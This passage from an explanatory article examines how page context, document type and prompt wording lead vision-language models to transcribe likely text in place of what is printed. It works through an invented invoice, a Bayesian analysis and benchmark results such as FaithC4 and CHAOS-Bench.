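# How page context, document type and prompt wording influence what AI models read in documents

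## How a model turns a page into text, and where expectations enter

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text, one short piece at a time. Businesses and archives use such models to read invoices, forms and old books, a job once done by optical character recognition (OCR) software. The model's output depends on the marks on the page. The surrounding words, the kind of document and the instructions that come with the image also affect the output, because they make some readings more likely than others. This usually improves the reading, but sometimes it leads the model to write the likely text instead of the printed text.

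An invented invoice from a plumbing wholesaler is dated 3 April 2026 and lists flange bolts, flange seals and a mistyped "flage gasket". The customer has 80 days to pay €1,430.00, and the page has no purchase order number. Four sources of expectation could each cause a model to make one error when reading this invoice.

| Source of expectation | On the page | A wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding words | "Flage gasket", between rows for flange bolts and flange seals | "Flange gasket" |
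| Document type | "Payment due within 80 days" | "Payment due within 30 days", a commoner term on invoices |
| Requested fields | No purchase order number | The customer number, under the label "purchase order number" |
| A value in the prompt | A total of €1,430.00, while the user's message mentions €1,480.00 | €1,480.00 |

The gasket error is an example of rewriting, in which the model replaces an unusual but legible string with the ordinary word it resembles. A model could also make a template-driven insertion, such as adding "incl. VAT" after the total because invoices often have it there, although this one does not. All of these outputs look like normal invoice text, so a clerk who checks only the output has no reason to question any of them.

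### From pixels to tokens

A model starts reading a page with its visual encoder. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the common design, in which the encoder cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A neural network then passes information between the patches, so each patch's vector also includes some information about its neighbours and the whole page. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens.

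Models vary greatly in how finely they sample a page. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, works on an image of 896 by 896 pixels. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), its encoder divides the image into 4,096 patches, then averages them down to 256 visual tokens. If a whole A4 page has to fit into that square, each token covers about 13 by 19 millimetres, or parts of four or five lines of small print.

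Commercial services have larger budgets, but they may still shrink a page. OpenAI covers images with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and its "high" setting for GPT-6 Astra allows 2,500 of them. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch needs 8,580, so the service reduces the page to a little over half its width and height. Print that is clear on paper can therefore be less clear in the image the model receives. For OCR, OpenAI recommends the "original" setting, which would keep this page at full size.

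A connecting layer then converts the visual tokens to the same format as text tokens, the word pieces that language models process, and the model combines them with the prompt in a single sequence. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the image, the prompt and all the text generated so far, as *CWCD* (2026) describes for medical reports. It selects a token (in many OCR tests, the most probable one), adds it to the text and repeats the process.

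Suppose the model has reached the misspelt row of the invoice and has written "Fla". The visual evidence, meaning the information the marks on the page give about which characters are there, favours "ge" as the continuation. The language prior, meaning how likely a piece of text is before those marks are considered, favours "nge". The model's probabilities at this step reflect both.

To transcribe a page, a model has to use the right part of the image at each step. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, traced how this happens. Certain attention heads, components that set how much each earlier position contributes to the current step, put their greatest weight on the image patches containing the text due next. Disabling those heads damaged transcription far more than disabling random ones. In the model Qwen2-VL-2B, 13 to 17 of the 20 heads most active in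 OCR were also among the 20 most active in copying passages from a text prompt. This overlap suggests one way a total in the user's message could end up in the output, since many of the same heads can copy from either the image or the prompt, but Huangfu and colleagues did not test that case.

The four sources of expectation enter this process at different points. Surrounding words have an influence inside the encoder, where patches exchange information, and again during writing, because the model's transcription of earlier rows is part of the context for each new token. Layout and headings indicate the document type, which has no separate input, and patterns learned in training supply the expectations that go with it. Requested fields and prompt values enter as ordinary prompt tokens alongside the image. In field extraction, the output format also makes the model more likely to supply a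 value, because a value usually comes next once the model has written the label "purchase order number" and an opening quotation mark.

Some newer systems loosen the left-to-right order. In *MinerU-Diffusion*, Dong, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that this order turns OCR into "language-conditioned reconstruction". Their model fills in the tokens of a block in parallel, over several rounds of refinement. Each block still depends on the blocks before it, so earlier text can influence later text. *Diffusion Drafts, AR Verifies* (2026) uses parallel drafting mainly for speed and keeps a left-to-right pass to check the draft.

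### The contrast with traditional OCR

Traditional OCR software recognises characters or lines with little or no help from a general language model. *PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system from Baidu. One small network finds each line of text and cuts it out. Another takes the line as a strip 48 pixels high, converts it into a left-to-right row of vectors, and predicts the characters at all positions at once. A branch that acts as an implicit language model is used only during training.

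The line recogniser never receives the rest of the page, a prompt or a list of fields, so its reading of the gasket line cannot be affected by the flange bolts in the next row or a total in someone's message. Expectations from within the line can still influence the reading, because the larger versions let positions along the line exchange information.

Traditional systems can have modest expectations about language, so Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) slightly overstate the case in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* when they say these systems have essentially no language prior. In Tesseract, a widely used open-source engine, choosing a language also loads a dictionary, according to Arch Linux's manual page *TESSERACT(1)*. Users can switch the dictionary off, or supply their own word list and patterns, such as the format of a telephone number.

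Zhang and colleagues report that their best model produced 93.2% correct outputs on a test of invented text, while four vision-language models produced between 72.6% and 85.0%. They attribute the gap to how each kind of system generates text. But the test is Baidu's own, and the systems also differ in training data and size, so the results cannot show how much of the gap comes from the generation method.

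Traditional engines and vision-language models can differ more clearly in the type of error they make than in overall accuracy. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested two traditional engines and five vision-language models on scans of Ancient Greek and Arabic books. The traditional engine Kraken, in versions specialised for such books, had the lowest character error rate in Arabic and tied for the lowest in Greek. The other traditional engine, Tesseract, came last in Arabic and did worse than most of the vision-language models in Greek. Only vision-language models got stuck in repetition, inserted formatting code, or wrote Latin letters inside Arabic lines.

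### Transcription and field extraction

Transcription means writing out the text of a page exactly as it stands. Field extraction means returning named values, such as an invoice's date and total. One model can do both. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model from Alibaba whose plain OCR prompt forbids "translation, paraphrasing, correction, or completion". For field extraction, the user gives the same model a list of field names or a template to fill. A list of fields with their types and permitted values is called a schema.

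The correct output can differ between the tasks. A transcription of the invoice must contain "3 April 2026", and "2026-04-03" would be an error. For field extraction, an accounting system may need the normalised date, or "Flange gasket" if the purpose is to match the row against a product catalogue. The correct form depends on the specification, which varies. The prompts for OvisOCR3, for example, require extracted values exactly as the image shows them. If the user asked for normalisation, an evaluation that marks a normalised date as a misreading tests whether the output matches a particular format, not whether the model read the date correctly.

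### Legible, illegible and absent text

An expectation does different things depending on what is on the page, and three situations need separate treatment.

The flage gasket is an example of text that is legible but improbable. The marks are clear enough to identify each character, but the characters form an unlikely string. A faithful transcription copies them as they appear. Lee and colleagues built the FaithC4 test set to examine this situation. They altered characters in ordinary web text, printed the result clearly on new pages and used the altered text as the correct answer. A model that turns "prbolem" into "problem" therefore makes an error, even though many readers would welcome the correction.

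If a coffee stain covers two digits of the wholesaler's tax number, the marks left on the page are not enough to read them, and an honest transcription leaves a gap or flags the digits as unreadable. He and colleagues (2025) studied illegible text by blurring or covering parts of document images, and their answer key left out characters that nobody could read. A guess from context can still be useful. It may well be right when the missing letters belong to a common word, but context gives almost no help with the missing digits of a tax number.

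Absent text, like the purchase order number, was never on the page, so any value the model fills in is wrong, however plausible. In field extraction, the correct output is an escape value, a permitted answer meaning that nothing is there. OvisOCR3 uses an empty string, and its training penalized filling fields that should stay empty.

Real pages also contain marks that fall between these situations, such as a faint "8" that could pass for a "3". Legibility also depends on the image the model receives after any shrinking, so a researcher who judges it from the physical page may misclassify an error. A single "hallucination rate" that combines all three situations cannot show whether a model overrode clear print, guessed at a stain or filled an empty box.

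### Counting errors

The two standard measures are the character error rate (CER) and the word error rate (WER). Both count the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate the output from the true text, and divide by the length N of the true text:

(S + D + I) / N

CER measures errors in characters and WER in words. The line "Payment due within 80 days" has 26 characters, including spaces, and five words. If the model writes "30" for "80", it has substituted one character and one word, so CER is 1/26, or 3.8%, and WER is 1/5, or 20%.

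On a full page, the same mistake barely changes the error rates. The English pages in FaithC4 average 3,531 characters and 599 words, so one wrong digit adds about 0.03 percentage points to CER and 0.17 to WER. Neither measure reflects the fact that the digit moves a payment deadline by 50 days.

The two rates can also differ. On the Greek pages, Karamolegkou and colleagues found the same median CER of 4.1% for Kraken and for LightOnOCR-1B, a vision-language model. The median WER was 11.7% for Kraken and 17.8% for LightOnOCR-1B, so the vision-language model got more words wrong with about as many wrong characters.

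Error rates also depend on how the text is prepared before scoring. Lee and colleagues collapse white space and remove special characters, which could hide a wrong currency sign. For Chinese, which has no spaces between words, they count only characters. Error rates from studies with different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

### The test for priming

An error that seems to come from expectation may have another cause. A model could misread "80 days" as "30 days" because 30-day payment terms are common, or because the encoder blurred the left side of the "8". The wrong output alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

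A controlled comparison can show whether an expectation changed a reading. The researcher keeps the marks at one spot the same, changes one source of expectation, and checks whether the reading at that spot changes. If it does, the change is priming. On the invoice, the researcher could keep the gasket row and replace the flange bolts and seals with taps and hoses. If the model writes "Flange gasket" among the flanges and "Flage gasket" among the taps, the surrounding words caused the difference. If it writes "Flange gasket" both times, the flange rows were not needed for the error, which could still come from a general preference for real words or a visual mistake. Priming can also correct a reading that would otherwise be wrong.

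Karamolegkou and colleagues came close to this design when they shuffled the order of words on a page while leaving the image of each word unchanged. The effect on the vision-language models was small, with median increases in CER below two percentage points. Moving a word has the side effect of changing how it falls across the patch grid. The traditional engines served as a check on such effects, and their error rates hardly changed. Experiments that alter only the prompt or the requested fields avoid this problem because the image can stay identical. If a model picks its tokens partly at random, researchers also need repeated runs to distinguish priming from ordinary variation.

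Huangfu and colleagues used the reverse arrangement, making pairs of images that differed in a single character but had the same surroundings and the same text already written. They kept the pairs in which the model read both versions correctly. These pairs help show how visual evidence reaches the output, but they cannot measure priming because the context never changes.

Evidence on priming comes from several sources. Probability theory predicts when a strong expectation should outweigh the marks on the page. Experiments can apply the test directly by changing the page's wording, the requested fields or the prompt. Measurements and interventions inside models trace which inputs affect a given token. Benchmarks on real invoices, receipts and forms record the errors that occur in practice, as do case reports from historical archives. But both rarely include a second version of the same page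 with a different context, which the test requires.

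## What probability theory predicts, and how predictable standard documents are

When print is hard to read, a reader who knows what the page probably says makes fewer mistakes than one who doesn't. Probability theory gives a rule for how much weight that knowledge should have relative to the marks on the page. The rule also predicts which mistakes will remain and how clear print has to be before expectations should stop mattering.

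### The rule for combining marks and context

For each word that might be at a given spot on the page, the rule is:

p(word | marks, context) ∝ p(marks | word) × p(word | context)

The left side is the probability that the page has this word, given the marks at that spot and the context. The first factor on the right is the probability that printing and scanning this word would produce these marks. The second is the language prior. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The reader computes the product for every candidate word, then scales the results to add up to 1.

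When there are only two candidate words, odds are simpler to use than probabilities. The reader takes the odds that context gives the first word over the second and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the marks are if the first word was written than if the second was. Researchers often work with log-odds, which turn the multiplication into addition.

Psychologists have long applied this rule to people. According to *Frequency effects in Linear Discriminative Learning* (2023), Dennis Norris's Bayesian Reader (2006) explains why people recognise common words faster by using a word's frequency as its prior. In *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025), Ding, Jäger and colleagues covered the top half of the word "hear", leaving strokes that fit "heal" almost as well. They had trained a version of Qwen2.5, a vision-language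 model, on such images, and it correctly favoured "hear", probably because that word is more common in the model's original training data and so had a higher prior.

The rule assumes that context changes which words are likely but not how a given word looks. This is usually reasonable, since the words "flange bolts" in one row of an invoice do not change the shape of "gasket" in the next. But if a worn printer leaves a gap in the left side of every 8, the other 8s on the page show what an 8 looks like on this invoice, and the first factor should be p(marks | word, context).

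The same assumption underlies the Morton-Massaro law, a finding about human perception in which context and stimulus each contribute a separate factor to the odds of a response. Movellan and McClelland illustrate the law in *Information Factorization in Connectionist Models of Perception* with an experiment in which people heard seven synthetic sounds, ranging between "l" and "r", after four different consonants. In the law's values for one listener, changing the preceding consonant from "v" to "p" multiplies the odds of one answer by about 8.8, whichever sound follows. Their later article, *The Morton-Massaro law of information integration* (2001), notes that combining information this way is optimal only if the environment has matching statistics.

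Movellan and McClelland also showed that a neural network can follow the law closely if stimulus and context reach its output through separate channels. Vision-language models mix the two, so their design does not guarantee that they follow the law, and researchers have to measure whether they do.

### The "Net 80" invoice

Suppose the plumbing wholesaler's invoice lists the payment terms as "Net 80", meaning that the customer must pay within 80 days. Suppose also that "Net 30" is 200 times more common on invoices than "Net 80". All the figures in this example are invented.

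| Print | Odds from context | Odds from the marks | Combined odds | Probability of "Net 30", the wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 200 to 1 for 30 | 20 to 1 for 80 | 10 to 1 for 30 | 91% |
| Clean | 200 to 1 for 30 | 10,000 to 1 for 80 | 50 to 1 for 80 | 2% |
| Clean, with a hint in the prompt | 2,000 to 1 for 30 | 10,000 to 1 for 80 | 5 to 1 for 80 | 17% |

With faint print, the marks favour the right answer, but the context favours the wrong one ten times as strongly. With clean print, the marks easily outweigh the context. In the last row, the user's mention of 30-day terms makes "Net 30" ten times as likely before the model uses the marks.

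A model that always writes the most probable text would write "Net 80" in both clean cases. If it instead chose text at random in proportion to its probability, it would write "Net 30" about once in 50 readings without the hint, or once in six with it.

A tenfold increase is justified only if the user knows something about this particular invoice. If the user mentions 30 days only because most invoices have those terms, the hint adds no information, and a model that treats it as new evidence counts the same expectation twice. Experiments that vary the prompt can measure how much hints change what real models read.

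### Fewer errors, but on the unusual values

In a hypothetical set of 201 invoices with equally faint print, 200 say "Net 30" and one says "Net 80". The first digit, whether 3 or 8, looks like itself 20 times out of 21 and like the other digit once.

A reader who uses only the marks misreads one invoice in 21, which is nine or ten of the 201. A reader who also uses the prior writes "Net 30" every time, because even a digit that looks like an 8 is ten times more likely to be a 3. This second reader makes one mistake, so the error rate falls from 4.8% to 0.5%, the lowest possible with the same information.

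But the one mistake is on the only invoice with unusual terms. The reader who ignored context had a 95% chance of getting that invoice right, while the reader who used context had no chance. Context still greatly improves average accuracy over all the invoices, although the reader who uses it never detects an 80-day term. That reader could be the worse one for an accounts department that checks invoices to catch exceptions.

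Reporting uncertainty would help. Ten or eleven of the 201 invoices have a first digit that looks like an 8. If the reader flagged these for a person to check, that person would very probably catch the unusual one. A plain transcription that says "Net 30" doesn't show that the digit was uncertain.

The prior also has to suit the documents. If this wholesaler gives half its customers 80 days, the two readings are equally likely before the print is considered, and the same faint print makes "Net 80" 95% probable. A model learns its expectations from its training data, which may differ greatly from one firm's paperwork or one archive's letters. If so, the model starts from the wrong odds and can be wrong too often even when it combines the evidence perfectly.

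### When clean print loses

An ideal reader should almost never misread clean print because of context. In the example, the marks favour "Net 80" by 10,000 to 1, so "Net 30" would be the better answer only if context favoured it by more than 10,000 to 1, which is 50 times the assumed odds.

If a model writes "Net 30" anyway, it has probably given the prior too much weight. On a logarithmic scale, where each unit multiplies the odds by ten, the prior contributes 2.3 units in favor of "Net 30" and the clean print contributes 4 against it. The model would write "Net 30" if it weighted the prior at more than about 1.7 times its proper value, or the visual evidence at less than about 58%. The output alone does not show which of these errors occurred.

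There are two other possibilities to rule out. The model's prior may be far more extreme than real invoices justify, or the service may have shrunk the page so much that the print is no longer clean. In the second case, the table's row for faint print applies, and "Net 30" is a sensible guess from poor evidence. Misspellings are harder to copy correctly than unusual payment terms, because a string like "flage" can be so rare that a model needs much stronger visual evidence to reproduce it.

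Research on text-only models suggests that language models may overweight their priors. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 tasks in which the input fully determines the answer, so how likely the answer is as text should not matter. GPT-4 was still more accurate when the answer was more likely. When it decoded a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. In one case the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

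If GPT-4 could only partly work out the letters in the cipher task, it was reasonable to fall back on a likely sentence, as a reader might with faint print. This explanation is less convincing for another task, writing a list of words in reverse order. Every word of the answer was in the prompt, yet accuracy fell from 97% for likely sentences to 53% for unlikely sequences. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and the size of these effects may be different in current models.

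A training experiment provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *LINGUDISTILL*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model partly to match the predictions of a text-only language model. Its average score on document and OCR tests was 0.461, against 0.592 for the same model trained on the same data without this matching. When they used the matching only on training data that depended less on reading, the score was 0.557. Too strong a language prior would produce this pattern, but so could poor guidance from the text-only model, which had never been trained on images.

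### How closely vision-language models follow the rule

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested the rule more directly in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They asked four open models 2,765 questions, 1,000 of them about document pages. Each question came with an image and a text passage that supported different answers. The researchers blurred the images to varying degrees and replaced varying shares of the words in the passages with random ones.

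For each question, they measured the model's log-odds between the two answers under four conditions: with the passage alone, with the image alone, with both and with neither. The last of these measures the prior. If the model treats image and passage as independent evidence, then:

log-odds with both = log-odds with passage + log-odds with image − prior

The formula subtracts the prior because both of the single-source measurements already include it, and it should count only once.

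This simple sum was a mediocre predictor. It worked much better once Barua and colleagues gave the image and the passage a fixed weight each, fitted separately for every model and set of questions. They fitted the weights only on cases with at most one degraded source, but when both were degraded, the weighted sum still explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in Gemma 3. Letting the effect of one source depend on the strength of the other barely improved the predictions. So the models combined evidence roughly as the independence assumption implies, but they didn't weight it as an ideal reader would.

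The document pages were especially sensitive to blur. Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the answer in the image when the image was sharp, but a mild blur moved it to the answer in the passage, probably because small print quickly becomes unreadable. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, also found that models shifted towards the more reliable of two conflicting cues, although many answers just copied the text.

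On document pages, two of the models gave the passage about two-thirds of the weight they gave the image, and the other two weighted them about equally. These fitted weights do not support a general claim that vision-language models give text too much weight. The passage could still determine a model's answer because it stated an answer outright, which made it stronger evidence than the image. Three models gave the prior about the weight that the rule prescribes, and Qwen3.5-4B gave it too little.

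This is evidence against the idea that models always overweight priors, but it doesn't come from transcription. The models chose between short answers, and the prior was the preference they showed when given only the question. In transcription, the prior comes from the words around the text being read. Barua and colleagues also varied only the evidence, not the prior.

### What a standard contract gives away

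The stronger a model's expectation, the more it can affect what the model reads, and standard documents can create strong expectations. One way to measure that strength is to hide part of a document and ask a model what was there.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) used 119 commercial contracts from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They hid one important clause in each contract and described a short dispute that the clause would settle. Six language models read the rest of the contract and chose among four possible answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

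| Contracts or clauses | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All 119 contracts | 87% |
| Promissory notes | 98% |
| Credit facilities | 95% |
| Employment agreements | 76% |
| Indemnification provisions | 61% |
| Clauses that match the usual market or legal default | 93.6% |
| Clauses that reverse the usual default | 59.8% |

The models are unlikely to have memorized the contracts. Two of the models have a published training cutoff of August 2025, and they did about as well on the 112 contracts filed after that date as on the full set.

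As in the "Net 80" example, errors were concentrated in the unusual cases. Arbel and Hoffman do not state how many clauses reversed the default, but their percentages are consistent with 22 of the 119. That would mean 79 correct answers out of 132 on the reversing clauses and 545 out of 582 on the others. The reversing clauses would then make up 18% of the contracts and account for 59% of the errors. This split is less certain than the overall result because Arbel and Hoffman had a model sort the clauses, and they call the evidence suggestive.

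All six models missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a default. One clause let a licensee sublicense its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent. The models also tended to choose the same wrong answer. If this pattern carries over to reading documents, agreement between two models is weak evidence that an ordinary-looking value is correct, since both may have made the same guess.

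The 87% reflects more than document type. A model that only recited standard terms would score close to zero on the reversing clauses, so the models must also have used the rest of each contract. A smaller test with three contracts gives an idea of how much each contributed. The models were right 88% of the time with the full contract and 68% with only its title. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the contracts to favour the opposite side, accuracy was 60%. The 68% includes some help from the question and the answer options. In another test, models could often tell who should win from the description of the dispute alone.

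The rest of a document can also mislead a model. One of the three contracts was for supplying bottles, and a follow-up question asked what price the manufacturer could charge for unwanted stock. The hidden clause allowed either the current price or the cost of materials plus storage. In 84 runs where a model had answered the main question correctly, it never got the price right, and in 81 of them it gave the contract price printed in section 1. Arbel and Hoffman think the models answered wrongly because this number was conspicuous.

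The models never saw the clause, so none of these errors is a misreading. Under the rule, a hidden clause gives no visual evidence for any answer, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 and the answer depends entirely on expectations. An ideal reader would also often choose the usual term and be wrong. The study therefore shows how much of a missing clause models can infer from the contract's type and remaining text. It does not show that a model would give the usual term when the page prints a different one.

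A success rate of 98% corresponds to odds of 49 to 1, which is more than enough to outweigh the faint print in the "Net 80" example. The odds would have to be about 200 times higher to outweigh the clean print. This comparison is rough because 98% is an average, and some clauses are far more predictable. The models also had to predict only what a clause would decide, whereas a transcription needs its exact words and numbers. To test whether such expectations can override clean print, researchers have to leave the text visible and change what it says.

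## Experiments that change the words on the page

To test whether a vision-language model's predictions can override clear print, researchers print text to which a language model would assign a low probability and check whether the vision-language model copies it as printed. Most researchers misspell words, and some replace words or change their order.

A misspelling changes the marks on the page. If a model then writes the ordinary spelling, it has changed a clearly printed word, but the surrounding words may not have caused the change. Evidence of priming has to come from words that stayed the same while the text around them changed.

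### Misspelled words on clean pages

FaithC4, the test set of altered web text by Lee and colleagues at Amazon, has 1,455 single pages: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. Each page has an original version and altered versions in which about 5% of the characters differ. Scrambling turns "standard" into "sdanartd", look-alike substitution into "stsndord" and random substitution into "xkpmewqi". The Chinese pages have no scrambled version because Chinese has no spaces between words. In the English pages, the alterations affect 4.1% to 7.7% of words. These words all have at least four letters, and numbers are never altered.

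Lee and colleagues ran 15 systems on these pages. They gave the general-purpose models a short instruction to extract all the text, with no warning about odd spellings. For English pages, the table shows how many percentage points each system's word error rate rose above its rate on the original pages.

| Systems | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional OCR (2 systems) | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.11 to 0.20 |
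| Vision-language models specialised for OCR (5) | 0.61 to 3.42 | 0.84 to 2.48 | 0.10 to 0.76 |
| General-purpose vision-language models, except Gemini-3-Flash (7) | 0.97 to 6.90 | 1.65 to 6.77 | 0.59 to 3.21 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.01 |

On an English page, one percentage point is about six words. The largest increases all come from one model, InternVL3.5-4B.

Lee and colleagues attribute the ranking to the strength of each system's language prior. Google's Gemini-3-Flash does not fit this explanation well, because it is a general-purpose model, yet the misspellings affected it about as little as they affected the traditional engines. Evidently, a model can have broad knowledge of language and still copy misspelled English words almost perfectly.

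The ranking is also less clear in the other languages. In Chinese, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-4B made slightly fewer errors on altered pages than on the originals, while the traditional engine Tesseract made slightly more. In Korean, Tesseract had the largest increase in errors of any system on random substitutions, although it already got 40% of words wrong on the original pages.

Larger models did not consistently handle scrambling better. Lee and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. The word error rate on original pages fell from 0.39% for the smallest model to 0.17% for the largest. Scrambling raised the error rate by 1.80 points for the smallest model, 0.97 for the 2-billion-parameter model, and between 1.44 and 1.64 for the three larger models. Four sizes of Qwen3-VL showed no steady improvement either. These figures come from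 a separate set of runs and should not be mixed with those in the main comparison, where the increase for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was 2.29 points rather than 1.48.

### How often models restore the original word

A higher error rate may mean that a model garbled the altered words rather than rewrote them. Lee and colleagues therefore sorted the errors at scrambled words and counted an error as "rewritten" if the output matched the original word. The resulting figures look high, at 58.63% for olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised for OCR, and 27.35% for Qwen3.5-4B. In their text, Lee and colleagues describe these as percentages of all altered words.

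These figures are almost certainly percentages of errors. The four error categories add up to 100%, which leaves no room for words that a model copied correctly. The increase in word error rate is also too small for them to be percentages of all scrambled words. Scrambling affected 7.3% of English words, so if olmOCR had rewritten 58.63% of them, that alone would have raised its word error rate by 4.3 points. The rate rose by only 3.42 points in total.

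Multiplying the share of errors by the error rate at scrambled words gives a rough estimate of how often each system really rewrote them.

| System | Scrambled words with any error | Share of those errors that are rewrites | Scrambled words rewritten (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% |
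| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |

All of these systems copied at least 89% of the scrambled words correctly. Rewriting was uncommon on these pages, and neither traditional engine rewrote any words.

Reading an altered word as the original was more common when Lee and colleagues asked about one word at a time. They highlighted a word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B what the highlighted word was. The model gave the original word for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters, but never for random strings.

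The model never restored a word that had been replaced with a random string. The string's letters give no clue to the original word, so the model could only have guessed it from the rest of the sentence. Its rewriting of scrambled words therefore seems to depend on their remaining resemblance to the real words, and not on context alone.

Word length mattered too. The breakdown by length covers 409 scrambled words, of which the model rewrote 20. Eighteen of these had four to six letters and two had seven. The model rewrote none of the 138 longer words. Lee and colleagues call this a clean cutoff, but even if the model rewrites 1% or 2% of longer words, a sample of 138 could still contain no cases.

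The highlighted-word test also produced many more errors of other kinds. Qwen3-VL-4B copied 69.2% of the highlighted scrambled words exactly, compared with about 96% when it transcribed whole pages. Asking for "the highlighted word" may encourage a model to answer with a real word, so the 4.9% is not a reliable estimate for transcription.

### Errors on words that nobody changed

Most of the extra errors in FaithC4 were on words that Lee and colleagues had not scrambled. On an average scrambled page, olmOCR made about 2 errors on the 44 scrambled words and about 21 on the other 555. On an original page, it made 2 or 3 errors in total.

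Among the general-purpose models, Qwen3-VL-4B had the largest relative increase in errors. It misread 0.40% of words on original pages and 2.93% of the unaltered words on scrambled pages, a rate 7.3 times as high. Based on its figures, olmOCR's error rate rose even more, about ninefold. The rates for Gemini-3-Flash and docTR, a traditional engine, were only 1.2 times as high on scrambled pages.

How the models read the unaltered words comes closer to testing for priming than how they read the scrambled ones, because the unaltered words are printed identically in both versions. Scrambling a word also keeps its letters, so its width stays roughly the same and the rest of the page should barely move. The results suggest that these models read ordinary words better when the surrounding text is also ordinary.

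Changes in layout could still explain part of the effect. Some look-alike substitutions, such as "rn" for "m", change a word's width, and on those pages even Tesseract made 2.7 times as many errors on unaltered words. Lee and colleagues do not say what the errors were. If the models skipped a line or lost their place after an odd word, the cause would not be that they expected a particular word and got it wrong.

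In the highlighted-word test, the model sometimes answered with a prominent word from elsewhere on the page. On a page listing audiobooks about the keto diet, the highlighted word was "health", and the model answered "keto" for all three altered versions. On a page about disruptive innovation, it answered "innovation" for "Leonardo". Lee and colleagues call this context leakage. They think the model answers with the page's most prominent word when it cannot read the highlighted one.

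When the highlighted word was altered, 3.8% to 4.0% of responses fell into a category of wrong answers that consists mostly of context leakage. But 2.8% of responses fell into the same category when the word was unaltered, so the alterations added only about one percentage point. On some pages, the model may have failed to find the highlighted word, which would also explain why it gave the same wrong answer whichever way the word was altered.

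### One changed letter

Models do much worse on a benchmark with smaller and rarer changes. CHAOS-Bench, introduced in *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), has 500 images of academic papers. *MonkeyOCRv2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that each page has two or three words made meaningless by changing one character. The score is the share of these words that a model keeps as printed. In the *HunyuanOCR-1.5* paper's comparison, scores ranged from 3.0% to 14.2%, and HunyuanOCR-1.5 scored highest. Liu and colleagues later reached 17.9% with their own model.

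Two of the OCR models were also in the FaithC4 comparison. MinerU2.5-Pro read 99% of the scrambled words correctly in FaithC4 but kept only 6.3% of the altered words in CHAOS-Bench. For DeepSeek-OCR-2, the figures were 94% and 6.3%.

The probability rule suggests two reasons for the gap. A word with one wrong letter looks much like the original, so the visual evidence against the original is weaker. A nonsense word is also less surprising on a page with 44 scrambled words than on an otherwise normal academic page. But the benchmarks also differ in layout, subject matter and scoring, and neither varies the number of misspellings separately, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. A single typo in a business document is more like the errors in CHAOS-Bench than those in FaithC4, so the low CHAOS-Bench scores are a particular concern.

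A training experiment suggests that the models can detect most of the changed letters. In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B on a mix of ordinary and altered pages and rewarded it for keeping the altered words. Its score on CHAOS-Bench rose from 4.0% to 59.9%.

General improvement in reading explains only part of this gain. Another version of the model, trained to imitate correct transcriptions, did almost as well on a general document benchmark (90.3 points against 91.2) but kept only 37.6% of the altered words. The training method therefore affected how faithfully the model copied misspellings much more than how well it read documents in general.

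Wang and colleagues also used GlitchText, a benchmark that puts errors into familiar passages on a plain background. Before training, Qwen3.5-2B corrected 14.9% of the errors, averaged over English and Chinese. The best version corrected 3.4%. The 14.9% rate is far above the rewriting rates in FaithC4, perhaps because a familiar passage makes the original word much easier to predict.

Models make similar mistakes with photographs of signs. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Shu, Lin and colleagues (2025) changed "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" on one sign and "PULL" to "PULLa" on another. Models such as Qwen2-VL still answered with the original words.

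Shu and colleagues then collected 1,740 test items from existing sets of photographs, choosing text such as isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. People scored 96.8 out of 100, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 45.3, and the best unmodified model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 48.3. These are older models, and the gap between people and models cannot be attributed to expectations alone, because the photographs also include partly hidden text, low contrast and unusual fonts. The edited signs are better evidence of rewriting, but they are individual examples and do not show how often it happens.

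### Changing the words but keeping their spelling

Misspellings make individual words unusual. Researchers can instead test the influence of the surrounding text by keeping the words intact and making the sentences strange.

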